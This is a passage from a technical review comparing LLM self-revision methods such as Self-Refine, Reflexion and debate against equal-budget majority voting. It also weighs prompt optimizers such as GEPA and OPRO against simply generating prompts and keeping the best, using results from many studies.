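Revision raises accuracy only if r/d exceeds p/(1 − p), where p is the share of first answers that are right, r is the rate at which the model fixes wrong answers, and d is the rate at which it breaks right ones. A model that is right half the time gains if it fixes wrong answers at a higher rate than it breaks right ones. A model that is right 95% of the time has to fix wrong answers at more than 19 times the rate at which it breaks right ones. The better the first answers are, the better the model's judgement has to be for revision to help.

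Even then, revision has only beaten a single attempt, not the fresh attempts that the same tokens would have bought.

### What a round of revision adds

Self-Refine, the loop of drafting, criticising and rewriting, uses a separate prompt for each step. The criticism prompt includes a few human-written examples of feedback that points to a specific fault and suggests a fix. The rewriting prompt includes all the earlier drafts and criticisms. The loop stops when the model generates a stop signal, or after four rounds at most, and the last version is the output.

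In each round of revision, the model gets to read a finished draft, with some guidance from the examples about what counts as good, but it gets no new facts about the question. That can be enough where checking is easier than writing. One of the tasks Madaan and colleagues used was to write a sentence containing up to 30 given concepts, and it isn't hard to see which concepts a draft has left out. The average score on that task rose from 29.0 to 49.7 over three rounds. In mathematics, however, ChatGPT found nothing wrong with 94% of the answers when giving feedback, so it had little to revise.

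*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) introduced a loop in which an agent attempts a task and an evaluator decides whether it succeeded. If the agent failed, a model writes a short note on what went wrong, and the agent tries again with its last one to three notes in the prompt. How much each round adds depends on the evaluator, which differed greatly between tasks.

| Task | How the loop learns that an attempt failed | Source of that information |
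|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, questions that need facts from several Wikipedia articles | The answer doesn't match the reference answer | The answer key |
| ALFWorld, household chores in a text-based simulation | The chore is unfinished and the agent is repeating itself or has taken over 30 actions | The simulation and a hand-written rule |
| Programming problems | The program fails tests that the model wrote itself | Running the code, though the model decided what the right output was |

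The HotpotQA gain of 20 points therefore depends on an answer key, which nobody has for a question they actually need answered.

### Early claims and weak baselines

Madaan and colleagues tested whether drawing more samples would work as well as refining. They had ChatGPT write four outputs without feedback, and human judges still preferred the refined output to all four. This test is strict in one way, because the refined output had to beat the best of the four. But a refinement loop with four rounds makes nine calls, so the budgets were unequal. The result is still decent evidence for revision on open-ended writing, where a majority vote isn't available.

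The 30-concept task had a different problem. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023; not the group that built RecRSI) points out that the feedback prompt described the task more fully than the drafting prompt did. When Huang, Chen and colleagues reran the original prompts, refinement raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1. They then put the fuller instructions into the drafting prompt, and a single call scored 81.8. Refining that output lowered the score to 75.1. Most of the apparent gain from revision had come from instructions that the original drafting prompt left out.

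Huang and colleagues also tested revision on reasoning questions, with and without an answer key used to stop revision once the answer was correct. With the key, GPT-3.5's score rose from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. Without it, the score fell to 41.8% after two rounds of revision.

Random guessing, helped by the answer key, could account for nearly all of GPT-3.5's rise from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA. Each question has five options. If someone knows that an answer is wrong and guesses at random among the other four, then among the remaining three if that guess is also wrong, they will be right half the time. Guessing this way on the 24.2% of questions that GPT-3.5 first got wrong would raise its accuracy to 75.8 + 12.1 = 87.9%.

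GPT-4 was better at keeping its right answers, but its accuracy on GSM8K still fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of revision and 89.0% after two. Because it started with so few wrong answers, it would have had to fix them at 21 times the rate it made right ones wrong to maintain its accuracy.

In *Reasoning in Token Economies*, the budget-matched comparison that Mirzaei later repeated, Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024) measured the judgement that such a ratio requires. They asked GPT-4 whether its own answers were correct. On GSM8K, it approved 99.2% of its right answers but caught only 15.6% of its wrong ones. On competition mathematics, it caught 46.1% of its wrong answers but rejected 8.9% of its right ones. On HotpotQA, it caught just 2.9% of its wrong answers.

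Reflexion did worst of the three methods that Wang and colleagues compared most closely, behind majority voting and multi-agent debate. With GPT-4 as its evaluator, it did little better than with a random one. With a perfect evaluator, it beat majority voting by a wide margin, but they note that a fair comparison would then be with another method that also has access to the correct answers.

Wang and colleagues found that the variety of answers fell with every round of debate, as the copies of the model read one another's answers and converged. In Huang and colleagues' test on GSM8K, two rounds of debate scored 83.0% using nine responses per question, while a majority vote over nine responses scored 88.2%.

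### The equal-token test

Wang and colleagues had only 100 questions per dataset. Mirzaei repeated the comparison in July 2026 with 150 questions each from GSM8K and MATH-500, using open Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Mirzaei tested seven methods on the two smaller models and four on the largest, which makes 36 comparisons across the two datasets. "Forced" Reflexion is Mirzaei's variant that always carries out three rounds of reflection, and Plan-and-Solve prompts the model to make a plan before solving. No method had access to the correct answer.

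The table gives, in percentage points, each method's accuracy minus the accuracy of a majority vote using the same number of generated tokens. An asterisk marks a difference that remains statistically significant after correcting for testing several methods on the same model and dataset.

| Method | 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5B, MATH-500 | 3B, GSM8K | 3B, MATH-500 | 7B, GSM8K | 7B, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
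| Single attempt | +1.9 | +3.2 | −1.1 | +5.7 | −1.5 | −1.2 |
| Plan-and-Solve | −0.1 | −0.2 | −1.7 | +4.9 | not run | not run |
| Reflexion | +3.9 | +1.7 | −1.4 | −1.5 | not run | not run |
| Debate | −5.2 | −5.6 | −2.3 | −2.4 | not run | not run |
| Self-Refine | −6.3 | −6.3 | −4.7* | −5.1 | −3.6* | −6.3* |
| Forced Reflexion | −5.0 | −9.0* | −5.3* | −4.2 | −5.5* | −10.1* |
| Self-judged best-of-8 | −7.7* | −8.1* | −4.9 | −14.1* | −2.6 | −2.4 |

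No method is significantly better than the vote. Of the 36 results, ten are significantly worse and 26 are not significantly different. All ten come from methods in which the model criticises, reconsiders or picks among its own answers. Under a stricter correction across all 36 comparisons, only the two largest deficits in the table remain significant. The individual results are therefore less reliable than the overall pattern, which is that the last three rows are negative in every column.

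Self-Refine seems to have lost because voting raised accuracy, rather than because revising lowered it. In five of the six settings, Self-Refine was exactly as accurate as a single attempt, probably because the rewrites seldom changed the final answer, yet it used roughly five times as many tokens. With 7 billion parameters, for example, both scored 88.7% on GSM8K and 66.7% on MATH-500, while voting with the same number of tokens as Self-Refine reached 92.3% and 73.0%.

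The experiment covered only mathematics and small models from 2024, and it tried only one untuned configuration of each method. Different wording or a different number of rounds might do better. With 150 questions, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about five or six points, so a small true benefit could have gone undetected. The intervals reflect only variation among questions, and would be wider if they included variation between repeated runs.

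The limit of 1,024 tokens per call also affects the comparison, because some MATH-500 solutions ran past it without stating an answer and were counted as wrong. This hurts a method with one final answer more than a vote, which can still be right after losing a few attempts. Mirzaei therefore repeated the analysis on only the questions that every method and every baseline sample had answered, of which there were 109 for the largest model. Self-Refine's deficit shrank from 6.3 to 4.5 points and was no longer quite significant. Self-judged best-of-8 went from 2.4 points behind the vote to 2.7 points ahead, which taken alone would be significant. These are the shorter, easier questions, so the second analysis isn't clearly better than the first. But it does make the finding that no method ever wins less secure for the 7-billion-parameter model than the table suggests.

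### Choosing among the same eight answers

Two procedures that use the same number of tokens can still differ in many ways. Mirzaei removed nearly all of these differences for self-judged best-of-8 by comparing the model's choice with the most common of the same eight answers.

Counting was more accurate than the model's own choice in all six settings. The gap was largest, at 17.3 points, for the 3-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, where counting was right 69.3% of the time and the model's choice 52.0%. At 7 billion parameters the gap was 2.0 points on GSM8K and 1.3 on MATH-500, and neither is distinguishable from zero. Small models choose poorly partly because of the order of the solutions. The smallest model picked whichever came first about three-quarters of the time.

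The gap closed mainly because the model's choice agreed with the count more often, not because larger models judge better. The two disagreed on 55 of the 150 MATH-500 questions for the smallest model and 24 for the largest. When they disagreed and one of them was right, the largest model's choice was right only a third of the time. It would need to be right more than half the time to beat the count.

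Weak evidence suggests that newer models have passed that mark. Yang and colleagues tested five lower-cost models from the current generation on 60 hard competition problems. Each model wrote three answers per problem and then picked one. If a model didn't name a choice, its first non-empty answer counted as its pick. Over 292 sets of three answers, the models' picks were right 186 times and a majority vote was right 182 times. The interval around this difference includes zero. Three answers are also a poor basis for a vote because all three may differ, and in that case the vote defaulted to the earliest. The judging step cost less than a fourth answer would have, so it may be a reasonable use of money. But at best it now does slightly better than a majority vote, whereas in Mirzaei's small models it did much worse.

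### A loop that stopped without anyone noticing

Reflexion looks respectable in Mirzaei's table, and on the smallest model it has the best result on GSM8K. It did well there because it never retried a question. Before each retry, the model has to judge whether its answer is correct, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model judged its answers to all 300 questions correct. Reflexion therefore generated 323 tokens per GSM8K question, compared with 292 for a plain attempt, so the compute-matched baseline was a vote over about one sample. Reflexion's lead of 3.9 points over that baseline is within the noise.

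Forced Reflexion, which skips that check, scored 71.3% on the same questions, and a vote using as many tokens scored 76.3%. The 3-billion-parameter model did not always accept its first answer. It stopped immediately on 77% of GSM8K questions but only 31% of MATH-500 questions, so the same code amounted to quite different methods on the two datasets.

Mirzaei does not blame the Reflexion paper or the idea of reflection for this, since a differently worded check might have led the model to flag more answers as doubtful. But a published score for any loop that decides when to stop is hard to interpret without the share of questions on which the loop did anything.

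### Feedback from outside the model

The case for revision is much stronger when something other than the model identifies the mistake. Madaan and colleagues found that Self-Refine's gain on mathematics grew from almost nothing to more than five points when an outside source told the model which answers were wrong.

Shinn and colleagues tested the parts of their Reflexion loop separately on 50 hard Rust programming problems. GPT-4 solved 60% in one attempt. Reflection without any tests lowered this to 52%, tests without reflection left it at 60%, and using both raised it to 68%. Each difference is only four problems, so these results are suggestive at most. They fit a result from MBPP, a larger set of Python problems, on which Reflexion scored 77.1% and a single GPT-4 attempt scored 80.1%. On MBPP, 16% of the programs that passed the model's own tests were wrong, so the loop often stopped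 too soon.

In ALFWorld, the baseline agent could also reset and retry, so the comparison matches the number of tries, though not necessarily the number of tokens. The baseline stopped improving after six or seven tries. With reflection, the agent kept improving and finished 130 of the 134 chores within twelve tries. This is good evidence that an agent can learn from failure when the environment reveals what failed. The improvement didn't carry over to a simulated shopping site, where Shinn and colleagues saw no sign of improvement after four tries and stopped the experiment.

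But outside information helps fresh attempts too, since a test suite can check twenty independent programs as easily as it can guide the repair of one. In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model gains more by reading why a program failed than by writing another and running the tests again. Both methods had the same tests and could produce the same number of programs.

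Whether repair beat fresh attempts depended on how the budget was divided between first drafts and repairs. On APPS, a collection of programming challenges, when GPT-4 wrote ten programs and repaired each failure once, for up to 20 programs in total, its pass rate was 1.05 times that of 20 fresh attempts. When it wrote only two programs and made ten repairs of each, its pass rate was 0.97 times that of 22 fresh attempts. Writing more first drafts makes it more likely that one is close to right, whereas repeated repairs of a bad draft achieve little. Olausson and colleagues found much the same when they counted tokens instead of programs.

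The gains from repair were larger on hard problems. For GPT-3.5, they reached 34% relative to fresh attempts on competition-level problems. This is what we would expect if the feedback view is right, but it is hard to predict repair's advantage on any given task, because the problems a model can easily repair are often ones it would solve on another try.

Revision seems to be limited mainly by how well the model diagnoses its own errors. When human programmers explained the faults in GPT-4's programs, 52.6% of its repairs passed the tests, compared with 33.3% when it explained them itself. Weaker models also did better when a stronger model explained the faults, and their revisions then beat fresh attempts at every budget. However, relying on a stronger model isn't quite self-improvement, and the budgets count programs without including the stronger model's higher price.

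Yang and colleagues' results on 100 competitive programming problems show how well models can do by using tests to choose among their programs, without revising any. Five models each wrote three programs per problem. Keeping the program that passed the most public examples gave 453 correct submissions out of 500. Letting the model choose gave 376, or 437 when the first usable program replaced the blanks left by failed choices. At least one of the three programs was correct in 457 cases, so choosing by public examples found a correct program in nearly every case where one existed.

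Wang and colleagues found an exception when they tested Tree of Thoughts, in which a model proposes partial solutions and judges which to continue, on a puzzle that asks the player to make 24 from four numbers. With GPT-4, the method beat majority voting by a large margin at equal budgets, and its accuracy fell steeply when random judgements replaced the model's. So a model's own judgement can be worth the compute it uses, at least in a puzzle whose partial solutions are easy to assess. GPT-3.5 did worse with this method than with voting.

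### Models trained to revise or to check

The loops described so far rely on prompts alone. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) considered prompting a model to correct its reasoning largely ineffective, and trained one to do it instead. They drew 64 answers to each training problem from a version of Google's PaLM 2 and built sequences of up to four wrong answers followed by a right one. They preferred wrong answers that resembled the right one, so that the model would learn to edit a mistake instead of starting again.

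The trained model still turned about 38% of its correct answers into wrong ones at the next revision, because its training examples included only wrong answers to revise. Snell and colleagues therefore chose from all the versions instead of keeping the last one. They used either a majority vote or a verifier, a separate model trained to estimate whether a solution is correct. With either method, a chain of revisions narrowly beat the same number of independent answers.

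The best mixture of revisions and new attempts depended on the question's difficulty. On easy questions, a single chain of revisions did best. On hard ones, starting several chains and revising each worked better, presumably because a first answer that takes the wrong approach is better replaced than revised. Choosing the mixture according to difficulty beat best-of-n with as little as a quarter of the compute, for instance with 64 answers instead of 256.

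This is the strongest equal-budget result in favour of revision, but it undercounts the compute used. It leaves out training and the estimation of each question's difficulty, which took 2,048 samples per question in the experiments. It also measures the budget in number of answers, which ignores the compute a revising model uses to reread its earlier answers.

Training seems to matter for checking as well. Mirzaei points to work by Fuxiang Zhang and others, who trained a model of about 7 billion parameters to verify its own answers and found that it beat majority voting. An untrained model of that size only matched majority voting. But a search can exploit a trained verifier's errors. Snell and colleagues found that using a trained verifier to guide each step of a solution beat best-of-n on small compute budgets but often did worse on large ones, because the search found flawed solutions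 that the verifier scored highly.

### Models that revise as they think

Reasoning models, which have become standard since 2024, blur the distinction between revising and trying again. They are trained to write a long chain of reasoning before answering, and within it they often check a step, drop an approach or start over. Revision can then mean letting the model think for longer, and the alternative is to use the same tokens to generate several shorter chains and take a vote among their answers.

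In *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model, on MATH-500 with reasoning chains of 1,024 to 8,192 tokens. Lengthening a single chain initially used tokens more efficiently than taking a vote among several chains of fixed length, although the vote reached the same accuracy up to 1.6 times sooner because its chains can run in parallel. Some of the longer chain's advantage may not come from revision, since a model cut off at 1,024 tokens may not have finished its first attempt.

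The benefit of revising an answer eventually runs out. *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models* (2025) compared having two open reasoning models revise their answers up to 40 times with having them generate ten independent answers. At the same number of generated tokens, the independent answers were much more likely to include a correct one. Revision improved the final answers of R1-Distill-32B until it had generated about 10,000 tokens, then stopped helping. Voting needs at least three answers to improve on a single one, so it could not compete with revision at the smallest budgets. Yang and colleagues cite work by Ghosal and others in which thinking for longer eventually did worse than parallel attempts with the same budget.

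Yang and colleagues' own experiment, from October 2026, is the most recent test of an explicit Self-Refine round. Only two of their models had room for a full critique. On the 60 mathematics problems, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 46 with one answer, at $0.051 per problem, and 48 after a round of criticism and revision, at $0.096. Two independent answers solved 47 at $0.098, and a vote over three solved 50 at $0.144. Of the two problems gained through revision, one had a wrong answer that the model corrected, and the other had no answer the first time. The other model, Qwen3-Next, went from 31 to 30 after revision.

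One round of revision left Qwen3-Next at 76 of 100 programming problems solved, at a cost of $0.025 per problem. Having it write two programs and keeping the one that passed more of the public examples raised the score to 82, at $0.038 per problem. DeepSeek's model already solved 99, so it could gain at most one more.

Revision did the most harm on longer tasks. When DeepSeek's model paused after every two steps to review its own work in simulated apps, it completed 55 of 160 tasks instead of 78. The reviews used tokens from the same allowance as the work and gave the agent no new information. One might have expected frequent review to be especially valuable here, because an agent can't discard a bad action as it can a bad draft.

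These samples are small, so differences of one or two mathematics problems mean nothing. Still, the results make it unlikely that self-criticism has become a large source of gains merely because the models are newer. They don't show whether this holds for the strongest models. Yang and colleagues ran Claude Opus 5.5 only once per task, as a reference, and it solved 57 of the 60 mathematics problems, so no method could have improved that score by much.

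### What would settle it

A decisive experiment would use a leading model on problems it solves about half the time, so that both revision and voting could improve accuracy. It would compare explicit revision, one longer chain of reasoning, and independent attempts with a vote, plotting the accuracy of each against total compute over a wide range. It would also report r and d, to show whether a poor result came from missing errors or from spoiling correct answers.

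An experiment to settle whether a model gains more from revising its answer than from trying again would need to be larger than any so far. The typical 95% interval in Mirzaei's experiment, which used 150 questions, was about five points either way. Since the width shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, an interval of two points either way would require about 1,000 questions.

If revision won by more than that without outside information, it would be strong evidence against the sampling view. If revision stayed level or behind even there, the case for revising without new information would be very weak, at least for questions with a checkable answer. For code, the equivalent test is to repeat Olausson and colleagues' design with current models, where both sides have the same tests and only one reads the error messages.

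## Whether prompt optimizers beat generating prompts and keeping the best

A prompt optimizer revises an instruction rather than an answer, so it can get feedback from training questions with known answers. This gives it an advantage over a model rereading its own solution. But generate-and-select can also use those known answers to choose among its prompts. The comparison therefore depends on whether a model writes better prompts after seeing how well earlier ones performed.

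### From picking prompts to learning from them

*Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues, 2022) introduced the earlier approach, generate-and-select, as Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE). APE gives a model a few inputs with their correct outputs and has it generate many prompts that might produce those outputs. It scores each prompt on a sample of training examples, drops the weaker ones, tests the rest on more examples and returns the best. APE beat a version without the search and selection on all 24 simple language tasks. Zhou and colleagues also tried a loop in which the model wrote variations on the best prompts so far. The pool improved, but the top prompt tended to stay the same, so they left the loop off by default.

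OPRO, from *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2023), shows the model how earlier prompts scored. Each request contains the 20 best prompts so far, their scores and three random training examples, and the model writes eight new prompts per step. An example in *Revisiting OPRO* (2024) lists openings for the answer to a grade-school math problem. "The answer is" scores 51, "Let's solve the problem" scores 72, and a blank opening scores 40. The model can see which openings scored higher, but not which problems were answered incorrectly with each one.

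*Promptbreeder* (2023) evolves a population of prompts. A model rewrites each prompt by following a second instruction, called a mutation prompt. The mutation prompts evolve too, so Promptbreeder comes closest of these methods to improving its own improvement process.

MIPRO is designed for systems that make several kinds of model call, each with its own prompt. *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (2024) describes how it writes all its candidate instructions at the start and collects worked examples to include with them. A Bayesian model then estimates which instructions and examples help, and suggests combinations to try. Since MIPRO doesn't rewrite its instructions based on results, it is closer to generating prompts and keeping the best, with a more sophisticated way of selecting, than to a loop that learns from failure. Recent comparisons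 usually test against a later version, MIPROv2.

### How GEPA works

GEPA gives the model much more to read: transcripts, scores and any written feedback from the evaluator, such as a list of requirements that an answer missed. Agrawal and colleagues set aside some training examples for validation. The model rewrites a prompt based on results from a small batch of the other examples. GEPA scores the new prompt on the whole validation set and adds it to the pool only if it beats the old one on that batch. If a system has several prompts, GEPA rewrites them in turn. When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average validation score.

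The "Pareto" in GEPA's full name, Genetic-Pareto, refers to how it chooses the next prompt to rewrite. It records which prompts score highest on each validation example. It discards any prompt if another does at least as well on every example and better on some. Then it picks at random among the remaining top scorers, favouring those that score highest on more examples. A prompt with a mediocre average can therefore be chosen for rewriting if it is the only one that solves a certain kind of question.

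In tests by Agrawal and colleagues on four tasks with Qwen3-8B, about half of GEPA's gain depended on its rule for choosing which prompt to rewrite. GEPA improved on the starting prompt by 12.4 points on average. When they kept the same reflection step but always rewrote the best prompt, the gain was 6.1 points.

GEPA is best known for the claim that it outperforms reinforcement learning with far fewer rollouts. It was compared with GRPO, which adjusts the model's weights and used 24,000 rollouts per task. GEPA used at most 7,051, scored higher on five of six tasks, and averaged 54.9 to GRPO's 48.9. GRPO scored higher on AIME-2025, a mathematics competition, by 38 to 32. With GPT-4.1 mini, GEPA averaged 65.2, compared with 58.7 for MIPROv2 and 59.1 for TextGrad, an optimizer that passes written criticism back through the system. The starting prompts averaged 53.0.

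None of these baselines simply generates prompts and keeps the best. The closest is MIPROv2 restricted to instructions, which averaged 57.1. GEPA beat it by eight points, which is encouraging for the view that feedback helps. But once a method like MIPRO has written its instructions, it uses any extra budget to test them, whereas generate-and-select would keep writing new ones.

### Removing the learning from two optimizers

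Following APE, Chen's Demonstration-Conditioned Prompt Search samples examples, writes prompts, scores them and keeps the best. Chen put this control inside two existing systems.

One was StablePrompt, a 2024 system by Kwon and others that trains a prompt-writing model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when its prompts score well. Chen froze the prompt-writing model and changed nothing else, so the difference between the two versions estimates how much the training adds. Both versions used a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model, with three runs each.

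| Task family | With learning | Frozen writer | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classification, GLUE and SuperGLUE | 76.7 | 77.1 | −0.4 (−2.3 to +2.0) |
| Text classification, BIG-Bench | 57.6 | 57.2 | +0.4 (−0.7 to +1.6) |
| Open generation, BIG-Bench | 63.0 | 60.7 | +2.3 (+0.2 to +4.4) |
| Working out an instruction from examples | 48.7 | 44.3 | +4.4 (+0.2 to +8.7) |
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 55.9 | 54.1 | +1.8 (+1.0 to +2.7) |

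Learning made no measurable difference to classification but helped on other tasks. When the task was to work out instructions, the frozen writer matched the learning version's score after Chen gave it 100 passes over the data instead of 30. This extra sampling cost $5.90 per run, less than the $9.98 for 30 passes with learning. Chen didn't run the learning version for longer, and it might have improved further too.

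On classification, the frozen writer cost about a third as much in dollars but took slightly more GPU hours. Its runs were cheaper because a model that isn't being trained needs less memory and fits on a GPU that costs less to rent.

### GEPA against generate-and-select

Chen's other experiment compared the control with GEPA on the six tasks from GEPA's own evaluation. In HoVer, a system must find evidence for claims across several articles. IFBench tests whether answers follow precise instructions, and PUPA tests whether a system can use an outside model without passing on private details. The table gives held-out scores for both models, with the same rollout budgets for each.

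| Task | GPT-4.1-mini: start | Generate-and-select | GEPA | Qwen3-8B: start | Generate-and-select | GEPA | Rollouts: generate-and-select / GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 36.1 | 59.0 | 65.0 | 40.3 | 61.3 | 63.3 | 1,020 / 6,871 |
| HoVer | 40.3 | 54.7 | 49.7 | 33.7 | 56.7 | 53.3 | 7,068 / 7,051 |
| IFBench | 48.1 | 51.5 | 49.8 | 38.6 | 43.9 | 40.7 | 620 / 3,593 |
| PUPA | 80.8 | 94.1 | 90.1 | 81.6 | 90.0 | 87.6 | 920 / 2,426 |
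| AIME-2025 | 40.0 | 48.0 | 48.0 | 47.3 | 55.3 | 59.3 | 320 / 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 55.8 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 65.0 | 65.1 | 70.6 | 620 / 1,839 |
| Average | 50.2 | 61.1 | 61.1 | 51.1 | 62.1 | 62.5 | 1,761 / 3,936 |

With GPT-4.1-mini, the averages are identical, but generate-and-select cost $7.70 per task on average against $11.34 for GEPA. With Qwen3-8B, GEPA is ahead by 0.4 points. Generate-and-select did better on IFBench, PUPA and HoVer with both models, while GEPA did better on HotpotQA and LiveBench-Math with both. The best result for reflection is LiveBench-Math with Qwen3-8B, where GEPA gained 5.6 points and generate-and-select gained almost nothing.

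These are single runs at unequal budgets, so they don't establish a ranking. On HoVer, generate-and-select first had 620 rollouts and scored only 45.7 with GPT-4.1-mini. Chen judged this budget too small and reran it with about as many rollouts as GEPA. With the first result, generate-and-select would have averaged 59.6 and there would have been no tie.

But the rerun is also the fairer comparison. Chen ran similar extensions on two more tasks, giving three comparisons at roughly equal numbers of rollouts. Generate-and-select won on HoVer by 5.0 points with GPT-4.1-mini and 3.3 with Qwen3-8B. On HotpotQA, 6,120 rollouts brought it within 1.3 points of GEPA with GPT-4.1-mini, but it remained 3.0 behind with Qwen3-8B. On LiveBench-Math, generate-and-select stayed behind because a larger budget raised its validation score but lowered its held-out score.

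At equal rollouts, generate-and-select did better on one task and GEPA on two, which is too little evidence to name a winner. The evidence does show that most of the improvement on many tasks needs no reflection. On HotpotQA with GPT-4.1-mini, for instance, generate-and-select achieved 79% of GEPA's gain with 15% of its rollouts.

Chen's generate-and-select prompts are also shorter, so they take less compute to use. On HotpotQA with GPT-4.1-mini, the generate-and-select prompt has 591 tokens and GEPA's has 2,105. On PUPA, GEPA's prompt accumulated many special cases from the transcripts used to optimize it, whereas the generate-and-select prompt contained a single general rule about what to remove, which worked better on new examples.

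### How much machinery reflection needs

GEPA combines reading failures with a pool of prompts and a rule for choosing among them, so Chen's comparison can't show which of these produced GEPA's advantage on HotpotQA. *SAGE* (Zhu, Smyth and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways to improve prompts for DeepSeek-V3.1, all of which read failures but differ in the rest. In the simplest, a model reads the best prompt so far and a summary of its errors, then writes random variations. The second adds an evolving population. In the third, a team of agents writes and runs code to diagnose the errors before proposing changes. All three used the same model to write prompts and made three proposals in each of ten rounds.

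| Task | Random variations | Evolution | Diagnostic agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial formulas | 85.5 | 85.5 | 86.5 |
| Labelling financial terms | 77.5 | 76.2 | 76.5 |
| Tasks in simulated apps | 78.0 | 79.8 | 79.2 |

Each method came first once, and no gap exceeded two points. Zhu and colleagues matched the number of proposals but not the tokens, so the agents probably also had a larger token budget. Once a model can read the errors, a more complex method seems to add little on these tasks. The experiment doesn't test whether reading the errors helps, because even the "random" method uses them.

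### Beating the starting prompt is an easier test

Most studies of prompt optimizers compare the final prompt with the starting prompt. This is useful to users but gives little evidence about the effect of reflection, because generate-and-select also beat the starting prompt in all 12 of Chen's comparisons, though once by less than a tenth of a point.

*Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (Lumer, Sen and colleagues, 2026) reports a gain from using GEPA on an agent that searches a collection of documents and writes a report with citations. The score depends on whether the answer is right, whether the cited pages exist, and whether those pages support the claims. GEPA used 24 training and 24 validation tasks, and the result was tested on 500 tasks about entirely different topics. The score rose from 0.702 to 0.781, with a 95% interval of 0.051 to 0.107 for the gain. Two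 more GEPA searches gave gains of 0.130 and 0.112, so the first gain wasn't luck.

Nearly half of the winning prompt consisted of answers copied from the training questions. These answers were useless, since the prompt's gain on the training questions was 0.090, about the same as on new topics. The useful part was a set of general instructions, such as attaching each citation to a single claim and checking that the cited page supports it.

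Lumer and colleagues then tested what feedback the optimizer needed to find those habits. In a separate set of searches, GEPA normally received a comment on each aspect of the citations, and the resulting prompts gained 0.075 on held-out tasks. When it received only one overall score, the resulting prompts lost 0.021. Each version had only two searches, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain, but the result directly supports the view that detailed feedback can improve prompts in ways a single score can't.

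They also removed the copied answers from the winning prompt to see whether a person could have written the remaining rules. On 100 tasks, the remaining rules recovered 57% of the gain, though their lead over the starting prompt was within the margin of error. The test is weaker than it looks because the rules came from the search, and a person who hadn't seen the optimized prompt might have written different ones.

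The study did not compare the optimizer with generating prompts and keeping the best. Run-time budgets also differed. In a sample of six queries, the optimized agent used 32% more tokens per query than the original.

Han and Kim (2026), in *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, found a clearer example of the same problem. GEPA, MIPROv2 and TextGrad raised accuracy on HotpotQA by 21 to 34 points, but their prompts made the model reason before answering. With output capped at 200 tokens, 14% to 47% of responses were cut off before the answer. Raising the cap to 1,024 tokens removed these failures, and accuracy rose further. At least some of the improvement may therefore come from longer responses, which a user could also get by adding one line to the starting prompt.

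### When optimization helps at all

The gain over a starting prompt also depends on how much room that prompt leaves for improvement. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026) started with one-line prompts because the optimizers had failed to improve a carefully written prompt in a pilot. They tested GEPA and SkillOpt, which edits a document of advice that accompanies the prompt, on two reasoning models.

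On MATH-500, GEPA raised Qwen3.8-27B from 82.8% to 90.4% and DeepSeek V4 Flash from 85.2% to 90.8%. Much of DeepSeek's gain came from stating the final answer in a form the grader could read, while Qwen also solved more problems. On HotpotQA, neither GEPA nor SkillOpt helped either model. GEPA returned Qwen's starting prompt, and SkillOpt's advice lowered the held-out score.

GEPA's large published gains on HotpotQA came from a different task, so they don't necessarily contradict this result. Agrawal and colleagues optimized a system that had to search for the relevant articles, so a better prompt could improve its choice of what to search for next. Giummarra and colleagues gave the model ten paragraphs that already contained the evidence, and a model that can read them well has less to gain from a longer prompt.

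In *Compile as Hypothesis*, Yang and Li (2026) argue that a better prompt can help when a model misunderstands what the task requires, but not when it lacks knowledge or space to answer. On hard questions from Humanity's Last Exam, they compared six arms: the starting prompt, a hand-written one and four optimizers, including GEPA. All six tied. With only two or three right answers out of 30 in each arm, that tie means little, but a repeat with 100 questions gave the same result. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, GEPA ran for 28 rounds without accepting any rewrite. When Yang and Li cut responses off at 150 tokens on another task, every arm scored close to the minimum.

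GEPA found a gain where the other optimizers hadn't, raising gpt-6's score on a financial analysis task from 0.704 to 0.844. (Yang and Li also report an optimized score of 0.891, but only 0.844 fits their stated gain of 0.14.) GEPA had partly inferred the grading rules from its feedback and written them into the prompt. Removing that passage lowered the score to 0.809, so about a quarter of the gain came from fitting the grader and the rest from clearer instructions.

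Many attempts at prompt optimization don't beat the starting prompt. *Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six methods on four tasks with Claude Haiku, running each method three times per task. Of the 72 optimized prompts, 49% did worse than the original. On one task, though, all six methods improved the score, by up to 6.8 points. If no run on that task did worse than the original, then about 35 of the 54 runs on the other three tasks did, or 65%.

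Zhang and colleagues argue that optimization helps when a task rewards an output format the model can produce but doesn't use by default. They also tested whether the best prompt for one part of a system depends on the prompt in another, and found no significant interaction. If this holds more widely, there is one less reason to optimize all of a system's prompts together, as MIPROv2 does.

A model can infer an unstated format from a few solved examples, so generate-and-select should do well on tasks that depend on one. Chen's results on IFBench and PUPA are consistent with this. Reflection can help more when the examples don't show what the prompt needs to teach. For example, a transcript shows which search query failed, which a model can't tell from the question and final answer alone. This may be why GEPA keeps its lead on HotpotQA, though nobody has isolated the cause.

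Reflection can also make a bad starting prompt worse. In *Reflection in the Dark* (2026), GEPA started from a defective prompt for grade-school math problems and lowered accuracy from 23.8% to 13.5%. An optimizer that included random restarts reached 87.6% from the same prompt. Chen's version of generate-and-select avoids this risk because it generates every prompt from fresh examples and doesn't use the starting one.

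### Small budgets and the choice of winner

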